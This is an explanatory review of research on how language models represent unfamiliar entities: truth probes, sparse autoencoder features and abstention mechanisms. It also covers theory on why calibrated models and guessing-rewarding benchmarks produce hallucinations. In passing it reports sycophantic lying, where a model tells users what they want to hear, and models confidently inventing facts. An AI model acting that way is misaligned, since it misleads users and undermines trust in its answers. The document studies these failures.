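Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested sAwMIL on 16 open models and three datasets: City Locations, Medical Indications (which drug treats which disease) and Word Definitions. They used about 55% of the statements for training, 20% for calibration and 25% for testing. They trained probes at many layers and reported the best one for each model, which probably inflates all the scores slightly. For models that did well on City Locations, the best layer was often near the middle.

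They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{a - \sum_k q_k r_k}{\sqrt{(1 - \sum_k q_k^2)(1 - \sum_k r_k^2)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of statements that the probe labelled correctly, $r_k$ is the share whose true label is $k$, and $q_k$ is the share that the probe labelled $k$. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that labels at random scores about 0.

The table shows averages over the 16 models, calculated from each model's published scores. The published scores for the last-token classifier on cities omit one model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained this classifier, an ordinary SVM with the same three labels, only on the final token.

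| Method | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Mean-difference probe with conformal prediction | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Last-token classifier | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, only statements it labelled | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, all statements | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The mean-difference probe scored 0.68 on cities, but a probe could reach that score without identifying a single invented city. A probe that labelled every statement about a real city correctly would score about 0.66 if it split the rest evenly between "true" and "false", and about 0.68 if it called all the rest "false". The actual probe may have made different mistakes that produced the same score. Still, the confusion matrices, which break down the labels each probe gave to each kind of statement, show that the two-label probes often confidently labelled "neither"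 statements as true or false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad write that sAwMIL outperformed the last-token classifier in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. Their tables don't quite match this count. The last-token classifier scored higher for nine of the 16 models on Word Definitions when only the final token was available. sAwMIL scored higher in all 48 combinations when every token was available.

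The comparison is also uneven because sAwMIL can abstain and the last-token classifier can't. The scores in the fourth row of the table apparently exclude the statements on which sAwMIL abstained. When sAwMIL has to label every statement, its average scores drop slightly below those of the last-token classifier on all three datasets.

The better argument for sAwMIL is that it works without anyone marking where a claim ends. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied the last-token classifier to every token and took the highest score, its average performance fell from 0.97 to 0.49 on cities, from 0.82 to 0.41 on medicine and from 0.89 to 0.54 on words. The performance of sAwMIL hardly changed. This stability would matter for finding a claim in the middle of a paragraph.

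For unseen entities, though, the largest improvement is from the mean-difference probe to the last-token classifier, both of which read a single token. Unlike the probe, the classifier was trained on invented names, so we can't tell from its score whether it detects missing knowledge or some other property of those names.

### Transfer to other subjects

A probe could do well on City Locations just by learning particular invented names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad kept each pair of names within one part of the data, but a name can appear in several pairs. Staakess might be in Marbate in the training part and in Soldovadago in the test part. If each invented city appears in four pairs, and 55% of pairs are randomly assigned to training, a city in the test part has about a 91% chance of also appearing in the training part ($1 - 0.45^3$).

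Testing a probe on a different dataset rules this out, because the names are different. The next table shows the average scores for sAwMIL when it has to label every statement. The last row, calculated from the number of statements with each label, is the highest score a probe could get without recognising any invented names.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicine | Tested on words |
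|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicine | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| *Benchmark: no invented names recognised* | *0.68* | *0.78* | *0.56* |

The probe trained on medicine scored 0.82 on cities, and the one trained on words scored 0.90. To score that high, they must have recognised many of the invented cities, even though their training included none. The scores on words also exceed the benchmark. The scores on medicine don't, so the probes tested on medicine may have missed every invented drug, or they may have recognised invented drugs but made mistakes about real ones.

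Training on cities transferred worst, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that sAwMIL may overfit to such a specialised dataset. Transfer worked better for chat models (0.77 on average) than for default models (0.68). The last-token classifier transferred almost as well as sAwMIL. Depending on the training dataset, it averaged 0.61, 0.74 or 0.77 on the other two subjects, compared with 0.63, 0.76 and 0.81 for sAwMIL. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad left out the statements on which sAwMIL abstained, sAwMIL's averages rose to 0.82, 0.88 and 0.86.

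*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that such partial transfer occurs because a model's activations contain some truth directions that work across many subjects and others that work only within one. In its experiments, probes transferred well between most kinds of statement but failed on some kinds of lying, including sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the kinds together restored strong results. The similarity between two probes' directions, after a correction for how the activations vary, predicted almost perfectly how well one would work on the other's subject ($R^2 = 0.98$). A "neither" signal could similarly combine one part that responds to anything unfamiliar with others that respond only to unfamiliar places or drugs.

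### Steering the model along the truth direction

A probe can find a pattern that the model doesn't use. To test whether this was true of their probe, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad gave the model an incomplete statement such as "The city of Riga is located in", then shifted the activations of the last token along the probe's direction for "true", or the opposite way. They measured how much each shift changed the log-probability of the correct country and of random tokens of the same length.

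The random tokens are necessary because any large shift may disturb the whole output. An invented example shows how the comparison works:

| | Shift towards "true" | Shift away from "true" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct country | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Random tokens | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The effect specific to the correct answer is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided such effects by the unexplained variation in the measurements, took the absolute value and pooled the results over the 48 combinations of model and dataset. For the larger of two shifts, they found:

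| Probe | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Significant effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL | 0.439 | 0.357 to 0.520 | 41 of 48 |
| TTPD | 0.411 | 0.332 to 0.491 | 40 of 48 |
| Last-token classifier | 0.334 | 0.267 to 0.402 | 34 of 48 |
| Mean-difference probe | 0.155 | 0.116 to 0.193 | 24 of 48 |

TTPD is a probe by Bürger and colleagues (2024) that uses one direction for truth and another for whether a statement contains a negation. Its effect is too close to sAwMIL's for the experiment to show which is stronger. Both have clearly larger effects than the mean-difference probe. Because the researchers took absolute values, the pooled effects also include cases where the shift towards "true" made the correct country less likely relative to the random tokens.

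The experiment is good evidence that many of these models use something close to the truth direction when they complete a statement. It provides little evidence about unseen entities, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad steered only along the direction for "true". They couldn't have run the same test on Staakess, which has no correct country. They could test the "neither" direction by shifting the activations along it while the model answers a question about Riga, and checking whether the model becomes more likely to say that it doesn't know.

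A strong steering effect also doesn't show that a direction is general. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that directions specific to one subject steered a model more effectively than general ones did.

### What the third signal might be

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that language models encode a third type of signal, distinct from true and false. Their results leave little doubt that the activations for "neither" statements differ from those for true and false ones. It is less clear what the difference represents, and there are at least three possibilities.

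The probe may react only to the odd spelling of names like Staakess, or to any unfamiliar name, even one with ordinary spelling. Or it may react to a lack of support for the claim itself, which is what "neither" means in the definition.

Transfer between subjects doesn't rule out that a probe is only detecting odd final words, because such a probe would also transfer from words to cities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used the same kind of letter-group generator for the invented names in all three datasets. Nearly every "neither" statement also ends in an invented word, such as "Marbate", "candigemia" or "greging", and sAwMIL takes its positive examples from that part of the statement.

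The researchers also show that sAwMIL assigns labels only once the statement reaches the country, whereas the mean-difference probe often labels words such as "the" and "city". This makes sAwMIL more convenient to use, but much of the difference comes from sAwMIL's training procedure, which treats every token before the country as a negative example, including those in "Staakess". So the result doesn't show that the model registers missing knowledge only at the country.

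Their other evidence is that the directions for "true" and "false" are not exact opposites. They argue that the directions would be if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of a single line. For sAwMIL, the effective rank was 1.93, where 1 would mean a single line and 2 would mean two fully independent directions.

But adding a third group can produce this result by itself. In the two-activation example, true statements average (2, 3) and false ones (−2, 3), so they differ only in the first activation and lie on a single line. Suppose that statements that are neither average (0, −3). A classifier for "true" has to separate (2, 3) from the joint average of the other two groups, which is (−1, 0) if they are equally large, so its direction is the difference, (3, 3). The same calculation for "false" gives (−3, 3). These two directions are at right angles, even though the example represents truth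 and falsehood as exact opposites. The angle shows that the "neither" statements lie off the line between true and false, but not that truth and falsehood need separate directions.

The problem resembles the one that Levinstein and Herrmann raised about truth. A probe that trained only on affirmative statements could mistake association for truth, and statements with "not" exposed the mistake. A probe that trained only on invented names could mistake strangeness for missing knowledge. To expose that, testers need statements for which the three explanations predict different labels:

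| Statement | If the probe reads spelling | If it reads unfamiliar names | If it reads lack of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known city with an unusual name is in its actual country | neither | true | true |
| A real but unseen village with an ordinary name is in a well-known country | true or false | neither | neither |
| The town hall in Riga has an even number of windows | true or false | true or false | neither |

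The statements for the middle row could be about villages with no matches in an OLMo model's training text. If sAwMIL labeled 90% of statements about invented cities "neither", but only 20% of those about unseen villages and 15% of those about well-known towns in the same countries, it would mostly be detecting odd names and missing the unseen entities it was meant to catch. If it instead labeled 85% of the village statements "neither", invented names would seem to be a good substitute for real unseen ones.

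Even 85% wouldn't show that the probe measures support for the particular claim, since a general reaction to unfamiliar names would produce the same result. The Riga statement helps separate these explanations, because the city and the words are familiar and only the fact is missing. A tester would need many such statements on varied subjects, and would have to check that the probe doesn't label every unusual sentence "neither".

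Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad limit their conclusions to the models they tested and to simple English statements that relate two things. Their probes detect only patterns that a straight boundary can separate, so a model might also encode its lack of knowledge in a form they would miss.

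## How a model tells a familiar name from an unfamiliar one

A probe that separates invented cities from real ones might detect a lack of support for a claim, or just an unfamiliar name. In at least some models, activations distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones while the name is being processed, before any claim about it appears. Researchers found this by breaking activations into parts they could inspect and then altering those parts.

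Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. A name such as "Staakess" might enter the model as three fragments that mean little alone. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced how Google's Gemma 2 models handle names. Early attention heads gather the whole name into its last token. Later heads copy facts about the entity from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. For the German town of Detmold, one of these later heads promoted the words "Germany" and "Westfalen".

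### Sparse autoencoders

Single activations are hard to interpret because each one usually plays a part in many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained separately from the language model, that expresses a token's activations as a combination of "features". An ordinary autoencoder can compress its input into a shorter list of numbers, as *Position* (2025) explains, but a sparse one can use a longer list in which most of the numbers have to be zero.

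Each feature $j$ has a direction $d_j$, a fixed list as long as the list of activations $x$. The autoencoder chooses a strength $z_j$ for each feature and adds up the results, along with a constant $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

In training, it tries to keep both the error and the number of active features small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of features with } z_j \neq 0)$$

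Suppose a token has only two activations, (1.2, 1.6), the constant is zero, and the autoencoder has four features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could reproduce the activations exactly with 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or with 2 of the third alone. The penalty on active features favours using the third alone.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels such as "true" or "known". Researchers name a feature after looking at the texts in which it is active, so a name like "unknown-entity feature" is their interpretation.

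Researchers can also strengthen a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations. In the example, adding 3 times the fourth feature's direction changes the activations from (1.2, 1.6) to (−0.6, 4.0), and the model continues from the new values.

### Features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,904 cities, 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database. They asked the models for facts about each one. For cities, these were the country, population, elevation and coordinates. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

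This standard is hard to meet for cities because three of the four facts are numbers. A town was left out if the model gave its country correctly but none of its figures. The label "unknown" describes only the model's answers. All these entities are real, and many of the unknown ones may have appeared in the training data.

For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names. A feature active for 70% of unknown cities and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 for cities. They then ranked features by their lowest score across the four entity types, so a feature that worked only for films would rank below one that worked moderately well for all four. They found the best features in the middle layers.

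In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active on "San Francisco", and the unknown-entity feature was active on the city name "Anthon". The unknown-entity feature was also active on "20 Angry Men" (the film is *12 Angry Men*) and on "Michael Joordan", so one extra letter can make a famous name look unfamiliar.

The closest they came to testing unseen entities was with 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff:

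| Model | Known-entity feature active | Unknown-entity feature active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The features mostly respond as their names suggest, but in both Gemma models the unknown-entity feature missed nearly half of the new songs. Some of these songs probably share a title with an older song or a common phrase.

### Strengthening and removing the features

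Ferrando and colleagues found the features in models without instruction tuning, then altered them in the chat versions. They asked about unknown entities and counted how often the model declined to answer. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost 100% of the time for all four types of entity. When they changed the model's weights so that no component could write along that feature's direction, it declined much less often.

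Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly, but it could make the model invent answers. For example, the model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent basketball player, but it made up an answer when the feature was strengthened.

These changes were large, typically about twice the overall size of the activations, so Ferrando and colleagues also strengthened random features for comparison. The replies about one obscure player, Leo Barnhorst, varied with the strength. The unaltered model's reply gave his birthplace as Berlin. At a strength of 200, the reply was that the model had no access to such personal details. At 800, the reply was about a soccer player called "Leo Barnhart".

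The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature on a well-known name, the later attention heads attended less to that name. The feature may therefore both make the model more likely to abstain and prevent it from using facts it has learned.

The effects on abstention were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the Llama model, strengthening the known-entity feature did not reduce abstention.

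Ferrando and colleagues also asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity. Its answers favoured "yes" even for unknown entities. Altering the features shifted these answers, though altering the known-entity feature had only a slight effect. A model can therefore contain information about whether a name is familiar and still answer inaccurately when asked about it.

### Abstaining by default

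In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) proposed a fuller account of what determines whether a model answers. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million features from a method related to sparse autoencoders. For a single prompt, they traced which features strengthened or suppressed which others.

The model wrote "Pickleball" when given the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text to continue. This is a reasonable continuation, because a sentence like that usually ends with a sport. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could find no record of him.

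Lindsey and colleagues attribute the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which the conversation format activates. In their account, the model tends to abstain in every conversation unless something suppresses that tendency. An unfamiliar name strengthens the tendency through a group of "unknown name" features.

When the user asks about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they inhibited those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

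The same mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the study, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

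| | Michael Jordan | Andrej Karpathy | Josh Batson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | His sport | One of his papers | One of his papers |
| Known-answer features | Active | Several weakly active | Inactive |
| Response | Correct | Wrong paper | Abstains |

Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to keep the model from abstaining, although it couldn't name one of his papers. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly inhibited the known-answer features, the model eventually abstained for Karpathy too.

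The account is incomplete. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer a question about Michael Jordan, and most of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to present successful cases.

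### A well-known city, a half-familiar town and an invented city

Lindsey and colleagues traced questions about people, so applying this account to cities is inference. If a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which country Riga is in, the name should activate known-entity features, which suppress the tendency to abstain, and the later attention heads can retrieve "Latvia". If the user asks about Staakess, little should suppress that tendency, so the model should say that it doesn't know the city.

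A model could make up answers more often about half-familiar towns than about completely unseen ones. If a town appears in the training data only in football results, its name is familiar, so the model may not abstain, but the model never learned which country the town is in. It would then have to guess, perhaps from the names of the opposing clubs.

A claim such as "The city of Staakess is in Congo" complicates this because it also contains a familiar name. "Congo" might activate known-entity features and partly suppress abstention. If so, the model would be more likely to judge that claim true or false than it would be for "The city of Staakess is in Marbate". The design that varies the city and the country independently could test this.

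### When the name is familiar but the fact is missing

Models often know some facts about an entity but not others. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, criticise Ferrando and colleagues for defining knowledge by entity instead of by fact, and report from their own data that Gemma 2 2B got some facts right and others wrong for 1,865 of 3,669 entities, about half.

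The gap between recognising a name and knowing a date associated with it widens as entities become more prominent. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) suggests that this is probably because a model learns a fact only if the fact itself appears often enough in the training data. A famous bridge's name, for example, appears in thousands of texts, but only a small fraction of them give the year it opened.

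Tamoyan and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would recall a particular fact. On Gemma 2 2B, the probes were 82% accurate, compared with 51% for a random baseline. But the researchers counted a fact as known if most of its tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions. The names of all 200 or so countries could fit in that list, so a model could be counted as knowing which country a city is in without having any information about the city.

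Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs that a model was about to answer wrongly. In the chat model Gemma 2B, they found a feature whose activation tended to differ between correct and wrong answers. Given one of each, this difference would identify the wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same feature is active on ordinary text about things that are unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire. However, some of the wrong answers were about unknown entities, so the 73% figure may partly reflect unfamiliar names rather than missing facts.

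*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and found that each doubling in size improved factual recall by roughly the same amount. A town that is half familiar to a small model may therefore be very familiar to a large one, though other towns will presumably be half familiar to the large model.

### Familiarity, frequency or spelling

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether unknown-entity features respond only to tokens that are hard to predict. On ordinary web text, they found almost no correlation between a feature's activity and the probability of the token it was active on. The highest value was 0.067, for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B.

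That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature that is nearly always off can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies across the whole text. If the feature were simply on or off, and the token probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.4, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that tokens with the feature were on average about 35 percentage points more predictable than the rest. A better test would compare unfamiliar names made of predictable tokens with familiar names made of unpredictable ones.

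Comparing invented names with obscure real ones is another way to separate familiarity from spelling. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, did this with four models from the Polish Bielik family. For each of four categories (athletes, cities, writers and musicians), the test used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names, with small villages as the obscure places.

Brzezinka measured how concentrated a layer's activations $a_i$ were at the end of the question, for instance with

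$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

This measure equals 1 if only one activation is non-zero, and 0.25 if exactly four are non-zero and equal in size. The idea was that activity would be more spread out for unfamiliar names than for familiar ones.

The table shows how well the better of two such measures separated groups of athletes. Each score is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. The last column shows how many of the 42 famous athletes the model described without error in all five attempts.

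| Model | Famous vs. invented | Famous vs. obscure | Obscure vs. invented | Described correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 4.5B | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 7B | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 10 |
| 11B | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 |

For cities, the scores for famous against invented names were 0.99 to 1.00.

The second column is good evidence that more than odd spelling is involved, because all the names in that comparison are real. The third column suggests that spelling plays some part, at least in the two larger models, although some of the obscure athletes' names may also have been slightly familiar to them. The smallest model's score of 0.70 could be luck, because Brzezinka reported the score from each model's best layer, and picking the best layer produced scores of about 0.70 in 5% of trials with shuffled labels.

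The last column shows that familiarity is different from reliable knowledge. The smallest model's activations separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but the model described none of the famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The judge was strict and penalised some answers that a length limit had cut off. With a more lenient judge, the scores were 6, 16, 24 and 33. Among the famous athletes, no measure reliably separated those a model described correctly from those it got wrong.

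These comparisons can't separate familiarity with an entity from the frequency of its name, because the names of famous entities appear often in the training text. OLMo's training corpus is public, so a tester could choose two groups of towns whose names appear in it equally often, with the corpus stating the country for only one group. If the known-entity feature were equally active for both groups, it would be tracking the town's name more than the fact of which country it is in.

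### Whether the mechanism holds in other models

Evidence from larger models is less direct. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on models up to Llama 3.3 70B to flag made-up names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. On the 70B model, a probe scored 0.87 on the same kind of scale as the table uses. This shows that a large model's activations carry information about entities the model itself makes up. The probes weren't trained for cases where the user supplies the name, such as a question about Staakess.

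Not every model abstains by default either. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B attempts an answer by default. All 147 refusals the paper analysed concerned things after the model's training cutoff, so hints of recency apparently triggered them. A search through 32,768 features found one that starts a refusal but none that marks a made-up answer. Without a hint of recency, a model like this might well guess a country for Staakess.

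The Bielik models also almost always answered. Brzezinka counted two refusals in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstention, but Google's Gemma 4 12B still abstained when given the same prompt. Over five attempts per athlete, it abstained every time for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Its activations separated famous from invented names slightly less well than Bielik's did, so the difference in abstention probably comes from how developers tuned the models after pretraining.

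## Why training leads a model to guess, and what teaches it to abstain

As the Bielik models show, a model can have a signal of familiarity in its activations and still almost never abstain. Training has to connect the signal to abstaining. Pretraining does little to connect them, because people who write about a town usually know where it is, and the model learns to write as they do.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

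The statistical argument about pretraining begins with an older problem: estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose someone collects 1,000 statements about where towns are, each drawn independently from the same source, and 200 of them occur only once in the collection. The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, uses these single occurrences to estimate the chance that the next statement will be a new one:

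$$\frac{200}{1000} = 20\%$$

This works because a statement removed at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the next observation. It is new relative to the other 999 only if it occurred once, as 200 of the 1,000 did. The method estimates the total probability of all unseen statements without a list of every possible statement, but it can't be used to determine which unseen statements are true.

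### Why a calibrated model makes things up

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied the estimate to language models. They considered "arbitrary" facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. By contrast, a model can learn a rule for deciding whether one number is smaller than another.

Kalai and Vempala's result concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they predict a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, the statements that a calibrated language model generates with a given probability should, on average, occur with that probability in natural text.

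Suppose statements absent from a model's training data make up 20% of future text. If the model is calibrated, at least about 20% of its output must also be statements absent from that data. The data doesn't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that output is false. The model could avoid errors by only repeating its training data, but it would be badly calibrated, because it would assign no probability to 20% of future text.

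In its simplest form, the bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$h \geq m - c - \frac{300F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $h$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $m$ is the Good-Turing estimate, $c$ measures miscalibration, $F$ and $H$ are the numbers of true and false statements, and $n$ is the number of training documents. With 1,000 documents, the last term is 0.22, so a Good-Turing estimate of 20% doesn't guarantee any false output. With the same estimate, a million documents, perfect calibration and a million false statements for every true one, at least 19.3% of the model's output must be false.

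The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
- Each document contains at most one of these facts, and the training data contains no false ones.
- False statements greatly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, and the unseen statements have the same expected frequency.

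Kalai and Vempala also prove versions that relax the last assumption. They show that the bound can't be much higher in general by describing a crude model that is nearly calibrated and errs no more often than the Good-Turing estimate. With the 1,000 statements, this model would repeat a statement from its training data 80% of the time and otherwise pick an unseen one at random.

### Adding questions and "I don't know"

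The simple bound works poorly for the question of which country a city is in. With 199 wrong countries for each right one, the term $300F/H$ is about 1.5, which makes the bound negative. The bound also leaves out the user's question and the option of abstaining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, added both. In their model, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and the training text contains either that answer or "I don't know". The Good-Turing estimate becomes $s$, the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

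$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. For cities and 200 countries, $2/E$ is about 1%. With a billion examples, the third term is about 0.5%. If $s$ is 20%, a perfectly calibrated model therefore gives a wrong answer at least 18.5% of the time. Real cities fit the assumption only roughly, since countries have different numbers of cities and some names contain hints.

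The proof compares generating answers with the easier task of judging whether they are valid. In the judging test, half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model's probabilities are used to classify them. If 20% of the valid statements are unseen and the model rejects them all, it misjudges 10% of the test. Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate in generated text is at least about twice the misjudgment rate, so here it is at least about 20%, the same as the unseen share of valid statements.

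They also explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration. Their $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model assigns more than a certain probability to training examples and how often it does so to its own output. If $\delta$ isn't zero, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, so training should reduce $\delta$. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward some responses over others.

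The 18.5% covers all questions, in the same mix as in the training text. For questions about unseen cities alone, a random guess would be wrong 99.5% of the time. A calibrated model could still abstain, but probably only about as often as the writers of its training text did. Kalai and Vempala point out that such a model is unlikely to break off and admit ignorance if its training data has no such retractions.

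### When a guess pays

After pretraining, developers could train a model to stop guessing, but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so guessing never scores lower. For example, a model that guessed at random which of 200 countries each of 1,000 unseen cities was in would earn about five points.

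Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but it might score "I don't know" lower than a passable response with invented details. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests wouldn't solve the problem as long as guessing improves scores on all the other benchmarks.

A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points, answering beats abstaining when

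$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 80% confident should answer, since it earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average. At 70% confidence, it would lose 0.2 points. To set a threshold $t$, a tester needs a penalty of $t/(1-t)$. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3.)

For unseen entities, the necessary penalty depends heavily on the form of the question:

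| Question about an unseen city | Chance that the best guess is right | Penalty above which abstaining pays |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 200 countries is it in? | 0.5% | about 0.005 |
| Is it in this country? (half the claims are true) | 50% | 1 |
| Is it in this country? (country chosen at random) | 99.5% | 199 |

Almost any penalty for wrong answers discourages a model from guessing which country an unfamiliar city is in. But if claims pair cities with randomly chosen countries, "false" would still be the best answer to "The city of Staakess is in Congo", even with the penalty of 9 that Kalai and colleagues suggest for a threshold of 90%. To teach a model to abstain on such claims, the training data has to include enough true ones.

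Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the penalty in each question. A tester could then check whether a model abstains more as the threshold rises. Asking a model to answer only if it knows may not be enough. DeepSeek-V3 was given that instruction when asked for Kalai's birthday, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) makes the same two-part case about next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests.

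### Objections to the theory

The bound applies only to calibrated models, so it does not mean that language models will always hallucinate. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never makes up an answer, though it would be a poor predictor of ordinary text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

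A more technical objection is that the bound doesn't always guarantee hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the bound makes hallucination unavoidable only if the probability of unseen facts exceeds an error term, which is roughly the number of true statements divided by the number of unseen ones. Unless we assume that unseen statements all have the same expected frequency, that term must also be multiplied by the number of training documents. If one statement in a million is true and there are a billion documents, the term is about 1,000, which no probability can exceed, so the bound guarantees nothing. This doesn't show that a real model would do better.

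The theory also leaves out important kinds of error. Models often invent references, even though most published articles appear in many reference lists, so few references should occur only once. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this and suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many facts. The theory doesn't cover a fact that appeared ten times in training but was not retained by the model, so the actual error rate can be well above the bound. Kalai and Vempala also allow that the minimum rate might be lower for real text, in which documents contain several facts and facts follow patterns.

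The scoring argument is harder to test. Kalai and colleagues surveyed common benchmarks and found that they reward guessing, but did not train the same model under different scoring rules, so we can't tell from their work how much of a model's behaviour this causes. The incentive is probably real, but developers can still choose to produce cautious models. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, declined far more of the Wikipedia questions in HalluLens than GPT-4o did.

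### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Instruction tuning can teach a model to guess even if nobody scores its answers. Suppose the training examples include a question about which country Bissau is in, with the correct answer, but the model learned nothing about Bissau in pretraining. One example may not be enough for the model to retain the fact, but the model can still learn to respond to unfamiliar names with confident answers.

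In an early study of this problem, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues tested models on questions without reference documents. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucinations at first but increase them later.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers later found the same effect in longer texts and in individual claims within instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues (2026) attributed the effect to forgetting, because new facts interfere with those a model has already stored. They reduced the damage by restricting how much fine-tuning could change the model's factual knowledge. Their explanation differs from the one that the model learns a habit of guessing, though both could be true.

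### Matching training answers to the model's knowledge

Becker and colleagues compared ways of keeping unknown facts out of instruction data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 3,468 prompts and responses written by volunteers. Besides standard fine-tuning on the original responses, they tried four methods:

- FLAME replaces responses that require factual knowledge with ones the base model wrote itself.
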